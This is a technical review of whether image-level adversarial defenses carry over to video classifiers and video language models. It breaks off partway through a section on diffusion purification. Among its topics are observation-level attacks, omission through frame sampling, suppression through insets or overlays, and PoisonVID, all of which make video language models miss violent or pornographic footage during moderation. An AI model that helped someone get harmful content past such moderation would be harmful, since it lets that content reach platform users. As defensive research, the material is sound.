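# Do image-based adversarial defenses work on video understanding models?

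## What a video model sees and where a defense can act

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Researchers discovered the problem in image classifiers in 2013, and many of the defenses built since then change the image rather than the model. These input-level defenses compress the image, smooth it, mask part of it, or redraw it with a generative model before the classifier processes it. A video is a series of images, so the same defenses can run on every frame, but they may not protect a video model.

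Whether a defense works depends on the attack. Some defenses hold up well against small pixel changes aimed at video classifiers, which assign a short clip one label from a fixed list. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-created each clip with a diffusion model and kept two classifiers at 79% to 86% accuracy, averaged over six attacks, while JPEG compression left the same classifiers below 12%. Input-level defenses do very little against attacks that hide plainly visible footage from video language models, which answer questions about a video in text. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of these defenses on five such models, and on average the models then flagged fewer than 5% of the videos they had previously missed. The results differ because of how a video reaches the model.

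### Bounded perturbations and patches

Most research on adversarial examples concerns changes too small for a person to notice. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, state the attacker's problem for a model M and an image I with the correct label ℓ. The attacker looks for a perturbation ρ such that

M(I + ρ) = ℓ′, with ℓ′ ≠ ℓ and ‖ρ‖ < η

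Here ‖ρ‖ is a norm, a measure of the perturbation's size, and η is the limit on it. Tests of defenses mostly use the maximum norm, max |ρᵢ|, the largest change to any single pixel value. A common limit is 8/255. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value in the picture up or down by up to 8 steps. A change that stays within such a limit is called a bounded perturbation. Jiang and colleagues allow only 4/255, though video gives the attacker far more values to alter. Their classifiers take 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors, or about 4.8 million values, compared with about 150,000 in a single frame.

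In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker changes only a small region but may change it by any amount. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a patch as a sticker. A standard classifier labeled a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence, but as a toaster with 99% confidence when the sticker was beside it. Anyone looking at the table can see the sticker, and the norm bound above does not describe it, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. Brown and colleagues warned that defenses built for small perturbations might not withstand large ones.

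### How a video becomes a label or an answer

SlowFast, one of the two classifiers that Jiang and colleagues defend, turns a clip into a label in the usual way. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that starts from 64 consecutive frames, about two seconds of ordinary video. One branch of the network uses every sixteenth frame, four in all, to extract what is in the scene, and a second branch uses every second frame, 32 in all, to extract motion. The network averages each branch's features over space and time, joins the two results, and passes them to a final layer that scores every possible label. To classify a whole video, the network scores three crops of each of ten evenly spaced clips and averages the 30 sets of scores. Frames in the second branch are a fifteenth of a second apart, so most of what is in one frame is also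 in the next.

A video language model has more difficulty fitting a video within its input limit, because people ask it about minutes or hours of footage. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of such a model. Frame sampling chooses K frames, and the model never processes the rest. A vision encoder, a network pretrained on images and text, turns each chosen frame into a grid of tokens, which are vectors that each describe one part of the picture. Token compression then merges or drops some tokens so that many frames fit into the language model's input. A common form pools a 14-by-14 grid into a 7-by-7 one, reducing 196 tokens to 49. A projector converts the vectors into a form the language model can take as input, and the language model combines them with the question and writes the answer.

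Two of these stages discard large amounts of information before the input reaches the language model. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a two-minute video has 3,600 frames, and 16 evenly spaced frames are eight seconds apart, so an event lasting a few seconds can fall entirely between two of them. Models that accept longer inputs can use more frames, but they still have a limit. According to Google's documentation, Gemini models by default sample one frame per second and use 66 or 258 tokens per frame, depending on the resolution setting. At the higher setting, the frames alone from an hour of video take about 929,000 tokens, which nearly fills a context window of one million.

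Sampling also doesn't have to be a single fixed step. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) announced a mode in which the model chooses segments and frame rates itself and fetches footage as it works on the question. Zhu and colleagues tested the older arrangement, in which the system picks its frames once (always 32 in their tests) and works only with those.

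### Where the defense enters the chain

Zhu and colleagues write the sampling step as S = π(V, q). From a video V and a question q, the sampling rule π picks a set S of K frame numbers, and V_S stands for the frames themselves. With a defense placed after sampling, their equations combine into one line:

y = h(g(d(V_S)), q)

The same line describes a video classifier if one leaves out the question.

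| Symbol | In a video language model | In a video classifier |
|---|---|---|
| V_S | the K sampled frames | the frames of one clip |
| d | the input-level defense | the input-level defense |
| g | vision encoder, projector and token compression | the layers that turn frames into pooled features |
| h | the language model | the final layer, which scores the labels |
| q | the user's question | none |
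| y | the answer in text | the label |

The defense d can change only the pixel values of the frames in V_S. Suppose two videos differ only in frames outside S, and one has a violent scene there while the other does not. If the sampling rule picks the same frame numbers from both, V_S is identical for the two videos, so d(V_S) and the answer are identical too. If the defense involves chance, the two videos still have the same probability of each answer. Therefore, no defense that acts only on V_S can recover a scene that sampling has skipped.

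A defense cannot change the pooling rule or the language model's weights, but d does supply the input to g. Enlarging a small region of the frame, or raising its contrast, could in principle help its content survive the pooling. Zhu and colleagues' claim that a defense cannot influence which features survive token compression or how the language model weighs them may therefore be too strong. However, the defenses they test are designed to remove a perturbation from the frame, so any such gain would be accidental.

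### Attacks on what the model observes

Every defense rests on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do and wants to do. The ten image defenses that Zhu and colleagues tested share the assumption that the attacker has added a limited disturbance to an otherwise fully visible frame. This disturbance can be a bounded perturbation or a patch of limited area. In both cases, the defense succeeds by removing what the attacker added.

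An observation-level attack keeps visible content from registering with the model, without using a bounded perturbation. The typical setting is content moderation, where someone uploads a video containing violence, crime or pornography that any human viewer would recognize, and wants the platform's model to report nothing. The model misses the content because of its own shortcuts, not because the attacker has disguised the footage.

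This can happen in two ways. In omission, few or no sampled frames contain the harmful content. The attacker wants the sampled set S to share no frames with H, the set of frames that contain the content, though in practice one or two may slip through. In suppression, every sampled frame contains the content, for example as a small inset picture or a transparent layer over the whole image, but it is lost inside the model. Zhu and colleagues express this as g(V′_S) ≈ g(V_S), meaning that after encoding and compression, the attacked video V′ and the harmless original V give the language model nearly the same input. Their formula places the whole loss in g, but their discussion also attributes it to the language model, h, giving too little weight to the visual signals it receives. This distinction changes little for a defense, which acts before both g and h.

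After complete omission, V_S contains nothing for a defense to work on. Under suppression, all the evidence passes through d, so missing frames cannot explain a failure there.

The threats also overlap more than these definitions suggest. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes PoisonVID, an attack on samplers that rank frames by their relevance to the question. Zhu and colleagues count it among their observation-level attacks because it causes omission, but it does this with a perturbation bounded at 8/255, which lowers the harmful frames' ranking until the sampler drops them. A defense that runs before the sampler would therefore face the kind of bounded perturbation it was built for, while one that runs after the sampler would mostly receive harmless frames. Zhu and colleagues write that the earlier attack papers evaluated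 no defense, but the PoisonVID paper reports seven, all placed before sampling.

### What the attacker knows and what the scores measure

A defense can look strong just because the attacker did not know about it. In a gray-box attack, as Jiang and colleagues use the term, the attacker knows everything about the model and nothing about the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows both and can attack them together as a single model. If f is the undefended model, d the defense and x the input, the gray-box attacker looks for a perturbation that fools f(x), and the adaptive attacker looks for one that fools f(d(x)). The standard definition, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), also requires the attacker to build the attack after the defense is completely specified, so that the defense's designers cannot adjust it afterwards and keep the old score.

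A defense that works against a gray-box attack can fail against an adaptive version of it. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, a method that shuffles the order of the frames kept 84% accuracy on one classifier under a gray-box attack, but only 13% under the adaptive version.

High accuracy in an adaptive test is good evidence for a defense only to the extent that the attack was strong. The usual attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would change the model's output. Rounding in JPEG compression blocks the gradient calculation, and computing the gradient through a diffusion model can exhaust the available memory. Attackers then use approximations, so a defense may score well only because the approximation was poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose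 designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them, and concluded that each defense needs an attack designed for it.

Results for observation-level attacks are easier to interpret. The attacks in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents* need no access to the model's weights and no trial queries, and the tests by Zhu and colleagues did not tune any attack to a defense. A defense that fails under these conditions has failed against an attacker who was not trying to get around it.

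Three scores recur in the tests. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked inputs. A defense usually lowers it, because a step strong enough to remove a perturbation also removes some real detail. Jiang and colleagues chose only videos that their classifiers already labeled correctly, so clean accuracy is 100% without a defense, and the defense causes any drop. Robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked inputs, and it means little unless the kind of attack is also reported, as the shuffling example shows.

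The harmful detection rate, or HDR, is the score that Zhu and colleagues use for observation-level attacks:

HDR = (missed videos that the model flags once the defense is applied) / (all videos that the model missed without it)

Each of their HDR figures is based on 100 harmful videos that the undefended model missed, so an HDR of 5% means the model catches five of them with the defense. The undefended model scores zero on these videos by construction, whereas robust accuracy also counts inputs on which the attack never worked. An HDR of 10% is therefore not as bad as a robust accuracy of 10%. HDR is also measured only on videos with harmful content. A defense that made the model answer "yes" to every video would score 100%, and only a count of false alarms on harmless videos would reveal the problem.

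### Two meanings of transfer

An image defense can "transfer" to video in two senses. In the first, which Jiang and colleagues study, the attacker still adds a bounded perturbation, but to a clip instead of a photograph. The difficulties here are practical, though they can be severe. Cleaning frames one at a time ignores what neighboring frames have in common, and a defense that already needs a lot of computation for one image needs many times more for a clip.

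It can also mean that the threat itself is new. Zhu and colleagues use the word this way when they take defenses built for perturbations and patches and set them against omission and suppression. The warning from Brown and colleagues about patches was an early case of the same problem within still images. (Papers on attacks often use "transferability" for something else, an adversarial example that also fools models other than the one it was made for. That sense has no bearing on how well a defense carries over.)

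A result in one sense does not settle the other. Suppose a defense d removed every bounded perturbation perfectly, so that d(x + δ) = x for any natural frame x and any permitted δ. Since δ can be 0, d(x) = x, which means the defense returns unperturbed frames unchanged. It would therefore change nothing in ordinary footage from an observation-level attack, the model would answer as it did before, and the HDR would be zero. An excellent purifier should thus have a detection rate near zero, as should a useless one. Conversely, a defense might alter a frame's contrast in a way that happens to help the model detect a transparent overlay, and still do nothing against a carefully computed perturbation.

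With patch defenses, the two goals can conflict. The right response to an adversarial patch is to find the foreign region and blank it out. But in a suppression attack that uses an inset picture, the foreign region is the evidence the attacker wants to hide, so a defense that located it perfectly and removed it would help the attacker.

Comparing the published numbers directly is also risky. VideoPure, the diffusion defense by Jiang and colleagues, appears in both of the main studies, with high accuracy in the first and an average HDR of 3.4% in the second. The second study used a video language model instead of a classifier, frames that may be seconds apart instead of a short clip, and a different attack. Readers can't tell from the two scores how much each change contributed to the gap. Measuring that requires tests that change one thing at a time, such as bounded perturbations against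 models that answer in text.

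## Compressing, denoising and randomizing each frame

Many older input-level defenses treat a perturbation as noise and use image-processing tools to remove it. Researchers developed most of them for still images between 2016 and 2019, and on video the defenses run on every frame. Each one assumes something about the perturbation, for example that it is very small or that it stops working when the picture shifts by a few pixels. An attack that violates the assumption can get past the defense.

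### Rounding: JPEG and bit-depth reduction

JPEG compression removes a perturbation by rounding. As Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) explain in *SHIELD*, the encoder converts the picture to one brightness channel and two color channels, stores the color channels at a lower resolution, and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A discrete cosine transform then turns each block's 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients, which give the strengths of 64 wave patterns ranging from uniform brightness to the finest ripple. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies by the step size again. The steps are larger for fine patterns because people barely notice those patterns. Das and colleagues argue that the rounding harms perturbations more than pictures, since attacks tend to add fine patterns.

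A small example shows both how this works and how it fails. Take a gray block in which all 64 pixels have the value 140. JPEG first subtracts 128 from each pixel, leaving 12, and the transform gives a coefficient of 8 × 12 = 96 for uniform brightness and zero for the other 63 patterns. Now an attacker raises some columns by 2 and lowers the others by 2, so that every row reads:

142, 138, 138, 142, 142, 138, 138, 142

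These stripes match one of the 64 wave patterns exactly, so the whole perturbation is in a single coefficient, whose value is 8 × 2 = 16. Suppose the step size is 16 for uniform brightness and 50 for the stripes. The brightness coefficient is 96, and 96/16 is exactly 6, so the gray value doesn't change. For the stripes, 16/50 is 0.32, which rounds to zero. Every pixel in the decoded block is therefore 140 again. The table repeats the calculation for stronger stripes and for a block that already had faint stripes.

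| Block | Stripe coefficient | Divided by 50 | Rounded | Coefficient after decoding | Stripes after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, attacked by ±2 | 16 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Flat, attacked by ±4 | 32 | 0.64 | 1 | 50 | ±6 |
| Flat, attacked by ±8 | 64 | 1.28 | 1 | 50 | ±6 |
| Own stripes of ±3, no attack | 24 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Own stripes of ±3, attacked by ±2 | 40 | 0.80 | 1 | 50 | ±6 |

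Most of a ±8 perturbation survives compression, and a ±4 perturbation becomes stronger, because rounding can go up as well as down. The last two rows show that even a very small perturbation can survive in a textured block. The clean and attacked blocks differ by 2 per pixel before compression and by 6 after it.

The step of 50 comes from Zhang and Gao (2021), who redesigned JPEG as a defense in *Countering Adversarial Examples*. They measured which coefficients perturbations alter most, relative to the picture itself, and used a step of 50 for those and 16 for the rest. They note that a change of at most ε per pixel moves a coefficient by at most 8ε, a limit that the stripes above reach. From this they derive a step of 16ε, so that the perturbation never moves a coefficient by more than half a step. Rounding then removes the perturbation if the original coefficient is a multiple of the step,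 but the last row of the table shows what can happen when it isn't. The step is 16 for a perturbation of ±1, but 128 for the common limit of 8/255. The largest step in JPEG's standard table at quality 50 is 121, and it applies only to a very fine pattern. Rounding every coefficient to a multiple of 128 would destroy much of the picture.

The same arithmetic applies to observation-level attacks. An inset picture that a viewer can easily see has large coefficients, which remain after quantization at any usable step size, so JPEG leaves the picture about as visible as it was.

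Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values themselves. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) kept 3 bits per color value, which leaves 8 levels instead of 256. If each level covers 32 neighboring values, a change of up to 2 can push 28 of the 256 values into a neighboring level, and a change of up to 8 can push 112. Values that cross a boundary jump by a whole level, so the perturbation disappears in some pixels and grows in others, as it does with JPEG.

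### Rebuilding the frame

Total variation minimization throws away part of the frame and fills it in as smoothly as the remaining pixels allow. Guo and colleagues drop pixels at random with a probability of one half and then solve

min over z of ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here x is the frame that the defense receives, z is the frame that it returns, and M is 1 for a kept pixel and 0 for a dropped one. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so the first term measures how far z departs from the kept pixels. The second term is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring rows i and neighboring columns j in each color channel k:

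TV(z) = Σₖ [ Σᵢ ‖z(i,·,k) − z(i−1,·,k)‖₂ + Σⱼ ‖z(·,j,k) − z(·,j−1,k)‖₂ ]

The weight λ, which is 0.03 in their tests, sets how much smoothness counts relative to accuracy. Speckled noise adds a lot to the total variation, because every rise and fall counts. A straight edge between two flat areas adds only its height, however sharp it is. The solution therefore flattens speckle and keeps edges, though it also flattens some real texture. The method relies on the perturbation being speckled too. A perturbation that changes smoothly across the frame adds little to the total variation, so the method does little to remove it.

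Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of clean photographs, so none of the attacker's pixels remain. Guo and colleagues collected a million such patches, each 5 by 5 pixels. The defense replaces each patch of the incoming picture with the most similar one in this collection, or with a random choice from the ten most similar, and joins the overlapping patches along the least visible seams. An attacker can still influence which patches the defense selects, so the method works only if a perturbed patch leads to much the same choice as the clean one. The result is a rough copy of the picture, which lowers the classifier's accuracy even when there is no attack.

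Pixel deflection makes smaller changes, replacing randomly chosen pixels with the values of close neighbors. This disrupts the attacker's finely tuned pattern but leaves the picture recognizable. A wavelet filter then splits the result into components at several scales and shrinks the weak ones, which removes the damage from the first step and some of the perturbation. Super-resolution defenses pass the picture through a network trained to enlarge clean photographs. The network redraws fine detail to match what it learned in training, which should replace the attacker's detail with ordinary texture.

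ComDefend replaces JPEG's fixed formula with a learned compressor. Jia, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *ComDefend*, trained two small networks together on 50,000 clean images. The first, Com, compresses each pixel from 24 bits to 12, and the second, Rec, rebuilds the picture from the compressed version. The training minimizes

(1/2N) Σ ‖Rec(Com(x) + φ) − x‖² + λ‖Com(x)‖²

where N is the number of images and φ is random Gaussian noise. The noise forces the first network to use values so far apart that a random disturbance can't turn one into another. The 12 bits then end up close to pure zeros and ones, and a small perturbation of the input should leave them unchanged. Since Jia and colleagues used no attacked images in training, ComDefend doesn't depend on a particular attack. However, the networks learn only to reproduce pictures accurately, and they have no way to tell an attacker's change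 from real content if the change is large or smooth enough to look like part of the scene.

### Adding randomness

Random resizing and padding slightly changes the picture's size and places it at a random position inside a larger frame. According to Zhu and colleagues, this destroys the perturbation's spatial structure. The defense leaves the perturbation in the picture and relies on it working only when every pixel is where the attacker expected it. An attacker can make the perturbation depend much less on exact pixel positions by preparing it for many sizes and placements at once.

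In randomized smoothing, the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent label. This method has a mathematical guarantee. If a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, receives the same label, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of all squared changes) below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p = 99%, the guarantee covers lengths up to 0.58. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 produces a length of about 12 in a single frame of 224 by 224 pixels, and about 69 in a clip of 32 such frames. Smoothing may still help against such a perturbation, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. The noise also lowers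 accuracy unless the model has learned to classify noisy inputs, and retraining the model goes beyond an input-level defense.

### Early results on images

The first large tests on images were encouraging. Das and colleagues applied gray-box attacks to 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and ran the photographs through an unchanged classifier. The attacks included DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and I-FGSM (also known as BIM), which takes repeated steps along the gradient, here changing each pixel value by at most 4.

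| Defense | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under DeepFool | Accuracy under I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.8% | 74.4% | 55.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 62.4% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 71.1% | 70.4% | 60.1% |
| Total variation denoising, weight 10 | 69.1% | 68.7% | 62.4% |

Mild JPEG compression undoes DeepFool almost completely, but this is weak evidence for the defense because DeepFool's perturbations only just succeed, so almost any disturbance makes them fail. I-FGSM's perturbations succeed by a wider margin. Stronger compression helps against them but lowers accuracy on clean images. Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) found a similar pattern in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, with perturbations limited to ±15. Accuracy under BIM was 1.6% without compression,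 3.1% with light JPEG compression and 45.2% with a heavier setting. JPEG2000, which uses wavelets instead of separate blocks, reached 51.1% at its maximum compression.

Guo and colleagues tested five transformations on ImageNet, again with gray-box attacks. Total variation minimization and quilting let an unchanged classifier label 30% to 40% of attacked images correctly, and averaging over 30 random crops raised this to between 40% and 60%, compared with 76% for clean images. New classifiers that they trained on transformed images did much better against attacks made for the original classifier. When the attacks targeted the new classifiers directly, JPEG and bit-depth reduction were weak again.

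None of these attackers knew about the defense. An attacker who does can get around the rounding by estimating the gradient as if the compression were absent, because a compressed picture looks much like the original. *Obfuscated Gradients* used this approximation, together with averaging over random choices, to reduce accuracy to zero both for the transformations of Guo and colleagues and for random resizing and padding. By the time anyone tested these defenses widely on video, researchers knew that the defenses' best image scores depended on the attacker not knowing about them.

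### The SECVID study

In *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, Song, Cong and colleagues (2024) compared several of these methods on video classifiers and proposed a new one, SECVID. They defended C3D, which processes 16 frames at a time with three-dimensional filters, and I3D, which also uses optical flow, an estimate of the motion between frames. Both classified videos of human actions from UCF-101 (13,320 videos in 101 classes) and HMDB-51 (6,849 videos in 51 classes).

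The test set contains 3,911 attacked videos. In every case, the classifier had labeled the original correctly and the attacked version wrongly, so accuracy without a defense is zero. The attacks come from three programs:

- U3D adds a smooth noise pattern, bounded at 8/255, that works on many different videos. It accounts for 1,806 of the attacked videos.
- Geo-Trap computes a separate bounded perturbation for each video.
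- StyleFool changes the colors and textures of the whole video and then adds finer noise, with no fixed limit on the total change.

Song and colleagues used Geo-Trap and StyleFool in two versions each, one aiming for any wrong label and the other for a specific one, bringing the total to five attack types. With two classifiers and two collections, each defense has 20 scores. The table gives each defense's lowest and highest scores, along with its clean accuracy on UCF-101. For comparison, it includes adversarial training, which changes the model itself.

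| Defense | Attacked videos classified correctly | Clean accuracy, C3D | Clean accuracy, I3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78.3% | 87.6% |
| Input transformations | 0–50% | 49.7% | 58.4% |
| Randomized smoothing | 6–32% | 65.6% | 53.8% |
| OUDefend | 14–57% | 59.7% | 55.3% |
| ComDefend | 18–85% | 69.3% | 78.6% |
| DiffPure | 54–71% | 71.5% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial training | 38–65% | 76.2% | 87.3% |
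| SECVID | 79–100% | 73.7% | 85.2% |

The input transformations here include cropping and rotating. Song and colleagues took them from the code that Guo and colleagues had published, but they don't report separate results for JPEG, total variation minimization or quilting, so the low scores don't settle how those methods perform. The scores are low partly because the transformations damage clean videos. C3D's accuracy on unattacked UCF-101 videos falls from 78.3% to 49.7%, so even if the transformations removed a perturbation completely, C3D would correctly classify only about 63% of the videos it got right before. Compared with that ceiling, the score of 50% against U3D on the same videos is fairly good, but damage to the picture can't explain the score of 0% against Geo-Trap's targeted version.

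Two of the defenses in the study were designed for video, but this did not guarantee better results. AdvIT estimates the motion from the three preceding frames, predicts the current frame, and flags the video if the actual frame differs too much from the prediction. It doesn't repair anything, so its score is the share of attacked videos it flags, which ranges from 9% to 31%. It also flags 3% to 4% of clean videos. Song and colleagues attribute the low detection rates to attacks that remain consistent from frame to frame, since AdvIT only looks for inconsistency. OUDefend is a restoration network that combines two internal versions of the video, one with fewer dimensions than the input and one with more. It did worse than ComDefend in most of the 20 comparisons and reduced clean accuracy more, even though ComDefend processes each frame on its own.

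### Why ComDefend's results vary so much

ComDefend's results have the widest range of any defense in the study, and the type of attack explains only part of that range.

| Attack | C3D, UCF-101 | C3D, HMDB-51 | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3D | 70.9% | 46.0% | 18.3% | 22.6% |
| Geo-Trap, any wrong label | 65.8% | 56.6% | 82.5% | 63.5% |
| Geo-Trap, specific label | 63.1% | 51.0% | 85.1% | 33.9% |
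| StyleFool, any wrong label | 42.2% | 18.8% | 75.0% | 63.1% |
| StyleFool, specific label | 54.1% | 45.4% | 38.5% | 43.9% |

Song and colleagues point out that ComDefend ignores consistency between frames. This can't be the main reason for the variation, because DiffPure, which redraws each frame with a diffusion model, also treats frames separately yet stays between 54% and 71%.

The attack's margin is a more promising explanation. In ImageNet tests by Jia and colleagues, with changes limited to ±8, a classifier behind ComDefend labeled 54% of still images correctly under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, but only 12% under BIM, which uses more of the allowed change. A video attack with a larger margin could likewise survive compression more often.

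The kind of perturbation probably also matters. U3D's noise is smooth, and StyleFool changes colors and textures across the whole picture. A compressor trained to reproduce pictures accurately will tend to keep both. This fits the low scores against U3D on I3D and against StyleFool on C3D, but not ComDefend's 71% against U3D on C3D or its 75% against StyleFool on I3D. The compressor works the same way whichever classifier follows it, so unless the attacks produced very different perturbations for the two classifiers, what remained after compression must have fooled one classifier but not the other.

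Some of the variation may be due to chance. The lowest StyleFool score, 18.8%, is based on 32 videos, and most Geo-Trap scores are based on fewer than 90. The U3D scores are more reliable, with at least 301 videos each, and they include one of the largest gaps in the table. Measuring how much of each perturbation remains after compression would help distinguish between these explanations, but Song and colleagues don't report this for ComDefend.

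### How SECVID works and how far to trust its scores

SECVID follows the same sequence as JPEG, but with learned parts. A convolutional network T converts each frame from 3 color channels into 12 channels, and a penalty during training pushes most of the values in them toward zero. A quantizer Q then replaces vectors in this representation with the closest of 1,024 stored vectors, which come from a clustering of the training data. A second network, R, rebuilds the frame:

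x̂ = R(Q(T(x)))

Song and colleagues trained both networks on the classifier's training videos, without attacked examples. They compared each rebuilt frame with the original, pixel by pixel and by the features an image network extracts. They also compared it with the previous rebuilt frame, shifted to match the estimated motion. Only this last comparison uses the order of the frames, and once trained, SECVID cleans frames one by one.

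SECVID's quantizer seems to matter most. Removing it lowered the share of U3D videos recovered for C3D on UCF-101 from 92.3% to 50.0%, while removing the comparison between neighboring frames lowered it only to 89.5%. These figures support the idea behind JPEG and ComDefend that forcing a picture into a limited set of values removes small changes.

Some of SECVID's scores are hard to explain, however. Its clean accuracy implies that it makes C3D misclassify at least 5% of the videos that C3D would otherwise label correctly. Three of the four Geo-Trap tests on C3D covered 180 videos in total, so about ten errors would be expected even without an attack, but there were none. The paper also reports two different scores for I3D on HMDB-51 under the untargeted StyleFool attack. The main comparison lists 83.0%, while two of the tests that remove parts of SECVID list 100% for the complete version.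 Finally, SECVID's score barely changed when Song and colleagues raised U3D's noise limit from 8/255 to 64/255, which is plainly visible, and it was 92.3% at both limits. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists this pattern among the signs of a weak evaluation, because an attack allowed much more noise should succeed more often.

The study's most important limit is that none of its five main attack types took any defense into account. Song and colleagues describe an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, but all five types were black-box attacks, which don't use the classifier's internal gradients. The researchers left out several stronger attacks because no public code was available. They expect SECVID to resist those equally well because it corrects the video before the classifier processes it, but earlier image defenses also corrected their input first and still failed. The scores therefore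 measure performance against attacks made for undefended classifiers, and they probably overstate how well any of the defenses would withstand an adaptive attack.

A separate test of what Song and colleagues call sparse attacks goes only slightly further. They placed a square patch of random noise over 5% of every frame, expecting SECVID's sparse representation to have more trouble spreading out a concentrated disturbance. With 75 videos for each combination of classifier and collection, SECVID recovered 72% to 89% and DiffPure 65% to 72%. This shows that SECVID can also handle a localized change of unlimited strength. Song and colleagues call the test adaptive, but they don't describe searching for a patch that fools the classifier and SECVID together, so it doesn't meet the usual standard for an adaptive attack.

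### Newer tests from 2025 and 2026

A more recent benchmark, *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), tests simple per-frame defenses under harder conditions. The researchers attacked a wide range of video classifiers on 100 videos from Kinetics-400, a dataset with 400 action classes, and limited most gradient attacks to 8/255. Where possible, the attacks took the defense into account. The table shows robust accuracy, averaged over the classifiers, for three of the seven attacks. MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with momentum carried over from one step to the next. The third attack, by Korhonen and You, originally targeted models that rate image quality.

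| Defense | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen and You |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Crop and resize | 9.2% | 16.1% | 56.0% |
| Rotate | 14.0% | 22.5% | 58.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 9.5% | 34.7% |
| Mirror the frame | 5.5% | 8.5% | 10.9% |
| Shuffle the frames | 5.3% | 8.8% | 24.9% |
| Median over neighboring frames | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.7% |

Even with the best of these defenses, the classifiers are wrong on more than three quarters of the videos under the two gradient attacks. Jiang and colleagues also found low accuracy with JPEG compression. The median over neighboring frames is the only defense here that worsens the results in all three columns. It relies on the perturbation flickering while the scene stays still, and an attacker who knows this can avoid flicker. Guo and colleagues had already warned of a related weakness in median filters, which is that an attacker can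 calculate gradients through them.

Rotating and cropping do much better against the attack by Korhonen and You. As with ComDefend, the score can depend more on the attack than on the defense, so an average over several attacks is of little use without the individual results. Plinskiy and colleagues include JPEG, randomized smoothing and VideoPure in their software, but their published comparison covers only the six defenses above.

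Tests on other kinds of video models are narrower. *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025) studies attacks that push a video up the results of a text search. Its new attack withstood JPEG compression and frame shuffling better than two earlier attacks did. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) used perturbations to stop Video-LLaMA, a video language model, from describing people's videos without permission. The perturbations still worked after the video was shrunk from 224 by 224 pixels to 112 by 112, or passed through an averaging filter, once the researchers had included those steps when computing them. These adaptive results suggest that simple smoothing protects a model that answers in text no better than it protects a classifier.

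*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) found that learned compressors trained to produce pictures people like can defend image classifiers without reducing their accuracy. However, these compressors are neural networks, so an attacker can target them too. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) reviews attacks in which a bounded perturbation makes the compressor return a badly distorted picture, and notes that a perturbation made for one compressor may also work on another. ComDefend and SECVID carry the same risk, because an attacker could include their networks when calculating a perturbation.

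Researchers have tested ordinary video codecs less, although most uploaded videos pass through one. Codecs such as H.264 predict each block from other parts of the video, then round the coefficients of the prediction error. A perturbation that stays the same from frame to frame might therefore survive differently from one that flickers, which per-frame JPEG tests can't show. *Protecting Your Video Content* found that its perturbations remained effective after conversion from one video format to another. But the conversion used FFV1, a lossless codec, so it doesn't show how much of a perturbation would survive the lossy compression that video platforms use.

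## Purifying frames or whole clips with diffusion models

Diffusion purification adds random noise to a picture to cover the adversarial perturbation, then uses a generative model to redraw the picture. The model is trained only on ordinary pictures, so the method needs no examples of attacks and works with any classifier. Its published scores on video classifiers are among the highest of any input-level defense, but they are especially hard to interpret. Calculating a gradient through dozens of denoising steps is difficult, and an attack that uses an inaccurate gradient makes any defense look stronger than it is.

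### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, the model for most later methods of this kind. A diffusion model learns by receiving pictures with known amounts of noise and estimating that noise. Its time scale runs from t = 0, a clean picture, to t = 1, pure noise. To generate a new picture, the model starts at 1 and works back to 0. DiffPure starts with the attacked image and adds noise only up to an intermediate time t*:

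x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

Here x_a is the attacked image and ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The function α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds) falls from 1 toward 0 as t grows, at a rate set by the noise schedule β. The formula weakens the image a little and adds noise.

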